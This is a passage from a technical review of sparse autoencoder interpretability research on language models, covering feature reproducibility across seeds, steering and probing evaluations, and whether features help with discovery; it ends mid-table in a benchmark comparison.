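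Training the same SAE from different random seeds tests uniqueness directly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two such SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. For SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared. The 30% that Chanin's 2026 audit cites is for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

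Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A probe for that concept could score well on one SAE and badly on another with the same design and training data.

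Absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Absorption gets worse when fewer features are allowed to be active, but the overlap between seeds increased under that condition. The SAE design also matters. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU SAEs than with TopK ones, and Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a close match between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size.

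In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the SAE's reconstruction quality. The unstable ones were active less often and responded more to details such as fragments of words.

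The unstable features pointed in different directions from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, as with the two ways of describing the weekday circle. If a concept lies in such a region, its single-feature score will depend partly on the random seed, even if every SAE preserves the information.

These percentages also depend on what counts as the same feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have identical decoder directions but never be active together, or have identical activations but decoder directions at right angles. Suppose one SAE has a broad feature and another splits it into four equal parts that are active on separate texts. Each part's activation similarity to the broad feature is only √(1/4) = 0.5, although the four together match it exactly, so a one-to-one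 comparison of activations with a threshold of 0.7 would find no match.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that one right set of features does exist. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from some underlying set, and prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active features per input. A dictionary with fewer features in total would need at least 2K active features on some inputs.

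The theorem doesn't contradict the blue square example, because the proof requires every combination of K features to occur, with strengths that vary freely. No object is both blue and red, and if "blue" and "square" always have the same strengths, one direction can replace both. How far the theorem applies to real models depends on how often concepts are linked in these ways.

Peng and colleagues also predict that larger SAEs should keep the most common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their features, while principal components mostly had no matches.

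The theory also predicts that broad features lost through splitting should return in large enough dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tracked a feature for words starting with "a". In an SAE with 512 features, it was active on 88% to 100% of the words in each of four groups. With 2,048 features, it was still active on every word starting with "ah", but on only 24% of those starting with "ab", 34% with "ap" and 39% with "as", which now had separate features. At the largest widths, the broad feature recovered. The drop disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones, so the feature missed words mainly because the sparsity was set too tightly.

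This is more optimistic than the conclusion of Chanin and colleagues, who found that changing width and sparsity was not enough to remove absorption. But they studied a language model's activations on single tokens, with dictionaries of up to about 65,000 features, and the results for embedding models may not apply there. Overall, the evidence supports a core of common features that most SAEs find, but it is much weaker for the rare features that make up most of a wide dictionary.

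### Whether reproducible features score higher

Two papers from October 2026 measured both reproducibility and probing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on little data with one trained on 500 million tokens, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives its results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The probing scores are for SAEs with about 16,000 features.

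| Training tokens | Features shared with the 500-million-token SAE | Accuracy at k = 1, L0 of 80 | Accuracy at k = 1, L0 of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 0.732 | 0.735 |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 0.787 | 0.757 |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 0.729 | 0.760 |
| 500 million | – | 0.765 | 0.704 |

The share of matching features rises about thirteenfold between 5 million and 50 million tokens, while the probing scores show no trend. Most of the differences in accuracy are within or close to the noise that Chanin's 2026 audit measured for this version of the test.

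*Beyond SAEs* introduces ConSDL, a method that makes dictionaries more consistent across seeds. Like BeFOND, it has no encoder, and it searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation. Across two language models and two image models, matched decoder directions from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.84, and their activation values had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE design on each measure.

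Probing scores did not improve with consistency. On the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, ConSDL's single-feature AUC was 0.73 for Pythia-160M, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for the six SAE designs. For GPT-2, it was 0.74, compared with 0.67 to 0.75. This may be partly because ConSDL's features are narrower. A ReLU SAE had one feature for baseball, while ConSDL had several, for subjects such as team names, pitching and field positions. If these narrow features recur across seeds, a low score for "baseball" is less likely to be an accident of training.

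However, a method can produce consistent features without producing correct ones. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time it runs on the same data, but those may not be the directions the model uses.

### Telling a poor dictionary from a mismatched label

A high single-feature score doesn't show that the feature covers every case of the concept, which matters for uses such as monitoring a model for deception. It also doesn't show that another training run would find the same feature. A low score is even harder to interpret without other evidence.

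| Possible cause | Effect of adding features to the probe | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The score jumps with a few features | The features are active on different examples, and each has a clear meaning |
| Absorption | The score rises slowly, since each added feature may cover only one word | On the missed examples, another feature adds the concept's direction |
| Composition | The score rises with each combination added | Each feature is active only when several concepts occur together |
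| Several dimensions | The score improves once the features cover the concept's dimensions | Different seeds give different features in the same region |
| Lost information | The score stays below that of a probe on the raw activations | A probe on the SAE's reconstruction also does badly |

These patterns can overlap, and some of them don't settle whether the SAE caused the mismatch. If a dictionary splits "starts with L" into capital and lowercase, the model might use two separate concepts, or it might use one that the SAE has divided. Training SAEs with more seeds shows whether the split is stable, and allowing more active features shows whether it depends on a tight sparsity setting, but neither test shows which version the model uses.

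To tell whether a model uses a broad concept such as "starts with L" or separate ones for capital and lowercase L, researchers need to intervene on the model, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short". They could remove the direction that capital and lowercase L have in common and test whether the model can still name the first letter. If it fails for both capital and lowercase, the broad label probably matches something the model uses, and a dictionary without a feature for it has missed something. If removing the direction specific to each case affects only words in that case, the narrow features are the better description. This check is easiest for concepts such as spelling, where researchers can ask the model a clear question. Even there, Chanin and colleagues could apply it only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, because attention has moved the first-letter information to another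 token by then.

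## Disputed point: whether weak steering is the fault of the feature or of its selection and strength

A feature can respond to a concept without making the model produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on the word "primary". Turning it up strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as though continuing from "primary". By contrast, the words that most activated a feature in layer 22 had nothing to do with hair, but turning it up to a suitable strength made the model write fluently about a girl and her messy hair.

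They call the "primary" feature an input feature and the "hair" feature an output feature. The input feature does affect the text, since "school" is a sensible word to predict after "primary". But a judge who checks whether the text is about "primary" will give it a low grade. Wu and colleagues took the concepts in AXBENCH from descriptions of the text that activates each feature, so an input feature could score badly there even if the SAE had captured the model's computation correctly.

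### The input and output scores

To tell the two types apart, Arad and colleagues first use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most directly promotes. They apply the model's final rescaling to the direction, then multiply it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token. This skips the layers between the feature and the output.

To compute the input score, the researchers collect 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token in each that activates it most. The score is the share of these tokens that are on this list. It was 0.82 for the "primary" feature and 0 for the "hair" feature.

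The output score requires an intervention:

1. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
2. Raise the feature's value by ten times the highest value that any feature has on the prompt.
3. Find the listed token that the model now ranks highest as its next token. Let p be its probability, r its rank and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
4. Calculate (1 − r/V) × p, and subtract the same quantity for the model without steering.

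The "hair" feature had an output score of 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. The rank makes almost no difference to the score. If a token has a probability of 0.01, at most 99 others can be as probable, so its rank is 100 or better. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the factor in brackets is then at least 0.9996. The output score is therefore practically the probability that the steered model produces one of the feature's own words. On a neutral prompt that probability is close to zero without steering, so a single steered run is enough.

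The researchers scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often made the model write words that appear alongside the concept rather than words for the concept itself. For example, one feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for forms of "have" made it write "been".

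Features in the middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs, scored low on both measures. A low score there doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is useless. Many later layers process what the feature adds, so a list of words read directly from its decoder direction may describe its effect poorly.

### What filtering gains

Arad and colleagues then tested whether features with high output scores steer better. They let the model continue 50 short prompts and counted how often the feature's listed tokens appeared. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average from 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no difference. The filter also helped among later layers alone, where the average started at about 0.8, so the improvement doesn't come only from selecting later layers. However, the output score and this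 test use the same list of tokens, so some of the improvement follows from how the features were selected.

AXBENCH is a more independent check because its judge doesn't receive the list. The researchers steered the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-9B with the same features and concepts as Wu and colleagues. The table shows the judge's overall score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
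| SAE, original AXBENCH result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the original result. However, rerunning the benchmark without a filter accounts for about 30% of the increase at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this difference. The filter itself raised the score by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31. Their SAE scores are only roughly comparable to the original scores for LoRA or ReFT-r1, because repeating the same SAE method moved its score by up to 0.25.

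The filtered SAE average also covers fewer concepts than the LoRA and prompt averages, which include every concept. Suppose a dictionary has a feature that steers perfectly for each of 40 concepts out of 100, and no useful feature for the other 60. Its average is 40% of the maximum. A perfect filter would raise that to 100% by dropping the 60 concepts, but a user who wanted one of them would still have no useful feature for it. Filtering does show that poor features had pulled the SAE's average down, and it lets a user avoid them without labelled data.

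### Features whose labels don't describe their effects

A feature can affect the output strongly, but not in the way its ordinary label suggests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a Qwen feature for AI disclaimers brought out a philosopher's voice at higher strength. They found a clearer case in Gemma-2-2B, where the passages that most activated one feature were disclaimers and comparisons between AI and people. Steering with it at −200 made the model drop the disclaimers and speak as a collective "we", and their checks detected no damage to the text. They argue that the label describes only when the feature is active.

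It isn't clear how common such switches are. The same researchers screened their 50 highest-ranked Qwen features, following a plan fixed in advance, and found no further coherent switch. At the strengths that changed the model's style, the text had already deteriorated too much to tell.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a feature has the same effect each time the model uses it. The researchers took prompts on which a feature was active and ran Gemma-2-2B on the SAE's reconstruction twice, once with the feature and once without. The difference between the two sets of next-token scores is the feature's effect on that prompt. If the feature acts like a fixed steering vector, its effects on different prompts should point in about the same direction.

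Some features can't behave this way because of their function. For example, a feature might help the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing it lowers the score for "apple" when the earlier word is "apple", and for "car" when it is "car". The feature has the same function on both prompts, but its effects on the vocabulary are unrelated. Hoang and colleagues call such features "pointer-like" and call features tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in, "value-like".

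The search for pointer-like features covered four tasks that depend on the prompt, including copying random words and translating. In a task with made-up labels, removing nine of these features cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other features of similar activity left it at 94% on average. Yet only three of the 239 selections across the four tasks and three SAE designs had effects that were consistently in one direction.

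Value-like features did little better on this strict criterion. Of the features that RAVEL's mask had selected for changing a city's country, 10,632 had enough data, and 25 of those (about 0.2%) had a single consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE design, had effects that varied within a few dimensions.

These figures don't mean that 99.8% of the features would fail at steering. A feature for France could raise the probability of "Paris" after one prompt and "French" after another, and a judge would accept both. The mask also selected thousands of features at once, many of which probably contribute very little individually. The results are stronger evidence against word lists, because a list of 20 tokens can't summarise an effect that changes with the prompt. They also suggest that no single strength or direction will give much control over an operation such as copying,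 however well someone chooses the feature.

### Choosing and naming features with labelled data

A wrong description can make a good feature look bad, because the judge then looks for the wrong concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with human-assigned topics, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball".

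1. Run the posts through Gemma-2-9B and a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 features. For each post, record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Treat each feature as a classifier that predicts a tag whenever this share is above a cut-off. Try cut-offs from 5% to 95% and keep the best.
3. Compare the predictions with the users' tags and give every pair of feature and tag a calibrated F1 score.
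4. Drop tags with too few posts (the researchers settled on a minimum of 50) and features with an output score below 0.001.
5. Keep the 50 best pairs on each forum, and use the tag as the feature's name.

The calibrated F1 adjusts for how common a tag is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives, as before. π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a reference share, which the researchers set to 0.001. The calibrated F1 is the F1 that the feature would have if only one post in 1,000 had the tag. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature finds 60 of them but also flags 20 posts without it. Its ordinary F1 is 120 / (120 + 20 + 40) = 0.67. Here w is about 10, so its calibrated F1 is 120 / (120 + 202 + 40) = 0.33. The calibration strongly favours features that rarely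 respond to posts without the tag, and it lets the researchers compare rare tags with common ones.

They then clamped each selected feature at 20 strengths while the model answered 20 instructions. For each feature, they repeatedly chose a strength using some of the answers and scored it on the rest. On several forums, the average score was close to the 0.58 to 0.60 that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but prompting still scored higher. A random sample of 100 features with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as low as the original SAE entry, so the new scoring method can't explain the improvement.

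The simpler names explain some of the improvement in steering. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions, presumably because "baseball" is easier to write about and recognise than a long automatic description. But on the concept grade alone, steering nearly caught up with prompting, which it had not done with the old descriptions. This suggests that the tags also match what the features do.

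The judge made some errors that no choice of feature could avoid. It gave a concept grade of 0 when a "Spain" feature made the model write its code comments in Spanish, and again when a "cavalry" feature brought horses into an answer about chickens. It could also grade too high. When someone asked for names for a video channel about applying to graduate school, a "dinosaur" feature made the model propose names for a dinosaur channel, and the judge gave full marks for following the instruction.

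More surprisingly, removing the output-score filter lowered the scores only modestly. The pipeline could find features that steer using only their activations, although Arad and colleagues had concluded that activations have little value for this purpose. The two results may be compatible because the pipeline only matches features that are active on more than 5% of the tokens in a post, which excludes most features for single words, such as the one for "primary". A feature that stays active throughout a discussion of baseball is more likely to represent the topic, and a topic affects what the model writes next.

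The method did not work everywhere. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried Llama-3.1-8B with a public set of SAEs, they could not steer it well.

### Whether labelled selection still tests the dictionary

This pipeline uses labels only to choose and name features that the SAE learned without them, so it is still compatible with the aim of using SAEs to find concepts without labels.

Selection also can't produce a good steering vector if the dictionary doesn't contain one. Among 131,000 random directions in Gemma-2-9B's activation space, the one closest to a given concept's direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07 with it. Steering with that direction at strength 500 would move the activation about 36 units towards the concept and almost 500 units at right angles to it. If features chosen with labels steer well, the SAE must have learned something about those directions. Applying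 the same selection to a dictionary with frozen decoder directions would test this properly.

The selected features are still a favourable sample. AXBENCH fixes a concept first and then tests whether each method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead search for the best-fitting combinations of feature and topic and keep 50, so a topic without a good feature drops out. Wu and colleagues also used labels to choose features in their SAE-A entry, but they had to find one for every concept, and their steering score didn't improve. The new result shows that the dictionary contains a good number of features that steer as their names suggest, but not that a user could expect to find one for a concept of their own.

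Whatever the cause of weak steering, prompting still works better in practice. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, useful mainly for checking whether researchers have labelled a feature correctly.

### Ranking features in groups

Selection becomes harder when researchers steer with many features at once. The usual method ranks features by how differently they respond to positive and negative examples, then adds up the top k. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested this method in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* with k from 100 to 1,500. As k increased, success rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell, so some features further down the ranking contributed nothing or counteracted the others.

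They also kept the top 50 features, replaced the next 50 with features drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the mixed sets beat the original top 100. With 32 attempts, a few would probably do so by luck, so this alone is weak evidence against the ranking. They attribute the result to feature splitting. If an SAE has split a concept into several similar features, the examples may activate one strongly and the others barely, even though all of them would steer the text in the same direction.

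Their remedy is to add each high-ranking feature's nearest neighbours by decoder direction, with less weight for less similar neighbours. In tests of steering away from toxic text, this raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 80.8% to 85.3% but made no difference on Gemma-2-2B (73.8% both times). Most of the other gains were between 0.5 and 3 percentage points.

Even the unmodified ranking beat a difference-in-means direction computed from raw activations, which succeeded 67.9% of the time on Llama and 70.8% on Gemma. This is a better result for SAEs than AXBENCH would suggest. But it depends on labelled examples and on a hundred or more features together, so it is evidence that the dictionary as a whole is useful for steering, but little evidence about any one feature.

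### Whether interpretability scores predict steering

If clear features were also good for steering, researchers could choose an SAE by its automated interpretability score. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 90 SAEs across three models, five SAE designs and six L0 values from about 50 to 820, all with about 16,000 features. It measured each SAE's average interpretability, then steered with 100 of its features, chosen at random, under AXBENCH's rules.

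They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. Take any two of the 90 SAEs. The pair agrees if the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better. Then

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

apart from a correction for ties. The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. That corresponds to agreement in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, where chance would give 50%. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and there was no clear sign of one for L0 values of 160 and above.

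Even this modest correlation may overstate how closely a feature's meaning is related to its steering effect, because the concepts for the steering test came from the same automatic descriptions that the interpretability score evaluates. A poor description would therefore lower both scores.

Wang and colleagues then tried to pick out the features that steer best by measuring how much the model's confidence changed when they turned each feature up. They calculated −log p with and without steering, where p is the probability of the most likely next token, and took the difference. If steering raises p from 0.2 to 0.6, −log p falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. They ranked features by the size of this change, tested several groups from the ranking, and kept the group that steered best.

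| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Choosing features this way roughly doubled the steering score on every model, which is good evidence that some features are effective even though an average over random features doesn't show it. The evidence that the method beats the output score is weaker, because keeping the best of several groups favours the method, and because the output score did much better for one SAE design on Gemma-2-9B (0.389 against 0.143). The criterion also doesn't measure what the feature is about, so a feature could pass by making the model more certain of almost anything.

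Among the selected features, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An SAE's interpretability score therefore does little to help predict how well its best features will steer. However, this comparison is between whole SAEs, so it does not show whether the clearer features within one SAE steer better than the others.

### Finding the right strength

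Even a well-chosen feature can fail if the steering strength is wrong. In an attempt to repeat the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration on Llama-3.1-8B with a feature for the Eiffel Tower, weak steering changed nothing, and strong steering made the model repeat the letter E. The model talked about the tower and still made sense only in a small range between the two, around half the typical length of the activation.

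The range of effective steering strengths varied with the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered a question about who it was by describing a large metal structure, while at 11 it produced gibberish. But when the prompt asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 made the model mention the tower. The strength that works best on average can therefore be wrong for many prompts.

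At the best average strength, steering scored 0.44 overall, compared with 1.67 for a prompt that told the model to mention the Eiffel Tower. Clamping the feature instead of adding it made more answers mention the tower, and penalising repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering with eight Eiffel Tower features from four layers was only slightly better than using one. In this case, careful tuning produced a noticeable effect where there had been none, but it didn't bring steering close to prompting.

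A feature's position relative to others in the dictionary gives some indication of how much steering strength it needs. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) chose features related to refusing harmful requests and looked for the lowest strength at which each one raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this strength with how crowded the feature's decoder direction was, measured by its average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours. The table gives the rank correlations for features that reached the 10-point target.

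| Model and layer | Features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.288 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.220 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.188 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 | about 0 |

The negative sign means that crowded features needed weaker steering than isolated ones. Using only the nearest neighbour gave a somewhat stronger correlation for layer 15 of Llama, at −0.266. The relationship disappeared near the end of Gemma-2-2B. Even where it held, it only helped to rank the features and couldn't predict the strength a given feature would need.

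This is probably because steering with one feature also pushes the activation along its neighbours' directions. If two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.4, adding the first at strength 5 moves the activation 2 units along the second. When the neighbours also promote refusal, the effects add up. Khan and colleagues found support for this in the strongest case, where the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of other features.

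This complicates the use of steering as a test. A crowded feature may do well partly because of its neighbours, so success at low strength is not a sign that the feature itself is specialised. An isolated feature may look ineffective only because its strength was set too low. Experiments that use one strength for every feature, as Oldfield and colleagues did when comparing layer types, will therefore tend to underrate isolated features. The evidence so far covers only refusal, and the researchers detected refusals with a list of phrases that missed over 40% of them in a check.

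### When the dictionary is at fault

If weak steering were due only to feature selection and strength, changing how the SAE learns would not improve it. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, changed only the training loss, by adding a small penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights. They trained TopK SAEs with and without the penalty on Pythia-70M, a very small model, and steered with randomly chosen features at the same fixed strength. A judge counted a steered text as a success if it was closer to the feature's description than the unsteered text.

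The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, while the average interpretability score hardly changed. The share of features that recurred across three random seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Descriptions also became slightly better at predicting which features would steer, but the correlation remained weak, rising from 0.06 to 0.14.

The doubling needs some qualification. The penalty switched off about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 usable features out of 16,384. The researchers sampled 300 of these and excluded the 115 that had no valid description. If we count all 115 as failures, the success rate is 8.0%, not much above the original 6.3%. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison. Still, how an SAE is built seems to affect how many of its describable features can steer.

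### Tracing a failure to its cause

Failure to steer at one strength is weak evidence against a feature. If the text goes straight from unchanged to broken as the strength increases, across a varied set of prompts, then adding this direction at this layer doesn't produce the concept. The feature may still detect the concept well, and the model may still rely on it, as it does on the features for copying.

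Weak steering is the fault of selection if another feature in the same dictionary does produce the concept. Checking every feature is rarely practical, because with 16,384 features, 14 strengths and ten instructions, a researcher would have to generate and grade about 2.3 million texts for one concept. The output score narrows the search and requires one run per feature, but it may miss features in the middle layers, where word lists work badly.

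A researcher can blame the dictionary for weak steering only after showing that none of its features works for the concept and that some other single direction at the same layer does. ReFT-r1, which learns one direction from labelled examples, gives a rough estimate of how well a single direction can steer, and it scored far below prompting at both layers tested in Gemma-2-9B. Much of the gap between SAE features and prompts therefore probably comes from the limits of adding one direction at one layer, which a better dictionary would not remove.

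Judging a whole dictionary would also require knowing the share of concepts for which it has a feature that works at a strength suited to that feature. Neither the average score of features that pass a filter nor the success rate of random features at one fixed strength measures this share.

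## Disputed point: whether known concepts are the right thing to test on

Sparse probing starts from a concept that someone has already named and labelled, and steering tests usually do too. Researchers choose a concept, such as French or the Golden Gate Bridge, then measure how well a feature detects or produces it. Some researchers think these tests miss the main use of a feature dictionary, which is to offer thousands of candidate concepts that nobody had to think of first. Someone who already knows which concept they want can train an ordinary probe or write a prompt instead.

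### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), three of whom later proposed the theory of atomic features, make this argument in detail in *Position*. They sort tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. The concept is an input when someone asks whether a text mentions dogs, and an output when someone asks what popular headlines have in common. The output may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, which a researcher can understand without knowing whether it attracts readers.

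In the studies where SAEs lost to simpler methods, the concept was an input. The successes that Peng, Movva and colleagues collect had concepts as outputs. One of them looked for hypotheses about news headlines:

1. The researchers turned each headline into a vector and trained an SAE on the vectors.
2. They selected the features that predicted how much engagement a headline got.
3. A language model described each selected feature, and the description became a hypothesis of the form "headlines about X get more engagement".

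Using the vectors with an SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than using the vectors alone, topic modelling or prompting a language model, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

Another success concerned how a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose lines ended in "it" and "rabbit". Using a decomposition closely related to an SAE, researchers found that a feature for words rhyming with "it" and another for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line, and interventions confirmed it.

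Peng and colleagues argue that discovery can tolerate unreliable features. Suppose a feature for questions is active on only 60% of the headlines that contain a question. Used as a detector, it would miss the other 40%. But if its description leads researchers to suspect that questions attract readers, they can test the idea by labeling every headline directly, so the feature's misses don't affect the result.

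The distinction fits the results well, but the researchers drew it after seeing those results. Newer studies test it better by comparing SAEs with other tools at finding something unknown, and SAEs have done less well in these studies.

### Whether an ideal SAE would win

A similar argument came up in the forum discussion of Subhash and Josh, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by two researchers from the 113-task study. A reader, Demian Till, imagined an SAE with no reconstruction error and one clear feature for everything the model represents at a layer. Such an SAE would be extremely valuable for working out how the model computes its answers. Till doubted that it would beat ordinary probes in the study, for three reasons:

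- The study used the same layer for every task, and the model may represent some concepts clearly only at another layer. An ordinary probe can make do with many weakly related signals.
- The model may not represent some concepts as a direction at any layer. Till's tentative example was whether one sentence follows from another.
- A concept may be made of many simple features, more than a sparse probe can use.

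Limiting a probe to a few features can make it much less accurate, even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose 101 independent properties are each present in half of all passages, and a passage is positive if it has more than 50 of them. A perfect dictionary has a feature for each property, but a probe on 16 of these features would be right only about 63% of the time. An ordinary probe could in principle be right every time. But so could a probe on 128 features, which the study also tried, so the limit can't explain every loss.

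One person replied that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovery. The same person still took the results as bad news, because features are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts but not the ones people need. In a reply about layers, someone accepted that using a single layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but expected the effect to be small.

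Till's argument weakens the inference that an SAE that loses a comparison must have learned a bad dictionary. The argument gives no positive evidence that existing SAEs resemble the ideal one.

### Why a discovery needs checking

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for chance matches.

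*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs and several other methods for studying AI models can produce plausible explanations even for random networks. It recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives.

A large dictionary makes lucky matches easy to find. If none of 16,384 features had anything to do with engagement, about 819 would still pass a significance test at the usual 5% level. Retesting the best 20 on new headlines would leave about one false discovery on average. Peng and colleagues have this kind of check in mind, and it works well for claims about headlines. To test a claim about the model, such as that it plans its rhymes, researchers have to intervene on it rather than just label more text.

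Neither check reveals which concepts the dictionary missed. If no feature represents a concept, researchers never form a hypothesis about it and don't notice that it's missing. Named concepts help reveal these gaps because researchers know what they should find. If a dictionary has good features for 70 out of 100 named concepts, it may have them for roughly 70% of unnamed ones. That estimate is probably too high, because people tend to name common concepts and SAEs learn common features best. Still, if a dictionary misses many named concepts, there is little reason to trust it to cover the unnamed ones.

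### Faults in datasets

Mislabelled and skewed data offer a practical way to test whether features can reveal something new, because researchers can confirm a fault once they know where to look. Features passed this test when they exposed wrong labels in a grammar dataset and stray full stops in ChatGPT's writing.

Ordinary probes exposed much the same faults. Subhash and Josh had believed that only SAE probes could do this, until Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, suggested checking. They still found features easier to use, and they expect an ordinary probe to fail when the accidental pattern is only the second or third strongest signal in the data. They did not test this, but suggested a benchmark in which people have to find many such faults in a short time.

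Peng and colleagues describe a related use on training data in which people choose the better of two chatbot responses. SAE features showed that, in some of this data, people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer might not have thought to check for either pattern.

### Searching a dictionary for a named concept

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents can search a dictionary of features. It gave ten agents 20 concepts, including Portuguese text, tax filings and cats. For each concept, an agent had to find the best feature among the 131,072 in a Gemma Scope SAE for the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-9B.

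The agent wrote its own test texts and sent up to 64 at a time to a tool, which returned either the most active features or the activation values of features the agent had chosen. It then submitted one feature. The researchers scored it on texts and prompts that the agent had not seen, using as a reference an expert-selected feature from Neuronpedia:

rank = 100 × 2r_expert / (r + r_expert)

selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUC − 1)

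steering = 100 × max(0, (T − T_control) / 4)

Here r is the feature's average rank by activation among all features on texts with the concept, so a lower r is better. The AUC measures how well the feature separates these texts from others, including deliberately confusing ones such as English texts about Portuguese. T is a judge's average grade, from 0 to 4, for how strongly the steered text shows the concept. T_control is the higher of the grades for unsteered text and for text steered with a random direction of the same length.

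For example, if the expert's feature has an average position of 10 and the agent's has 30, the rank score is 50. An AUC of 0.95 gives a selectivity of 90. Grades of 2.4 when steering with the feature, 0.2 without steering and 0.4 when steering with the random direction give a steering score of 50.

| Selected by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
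| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
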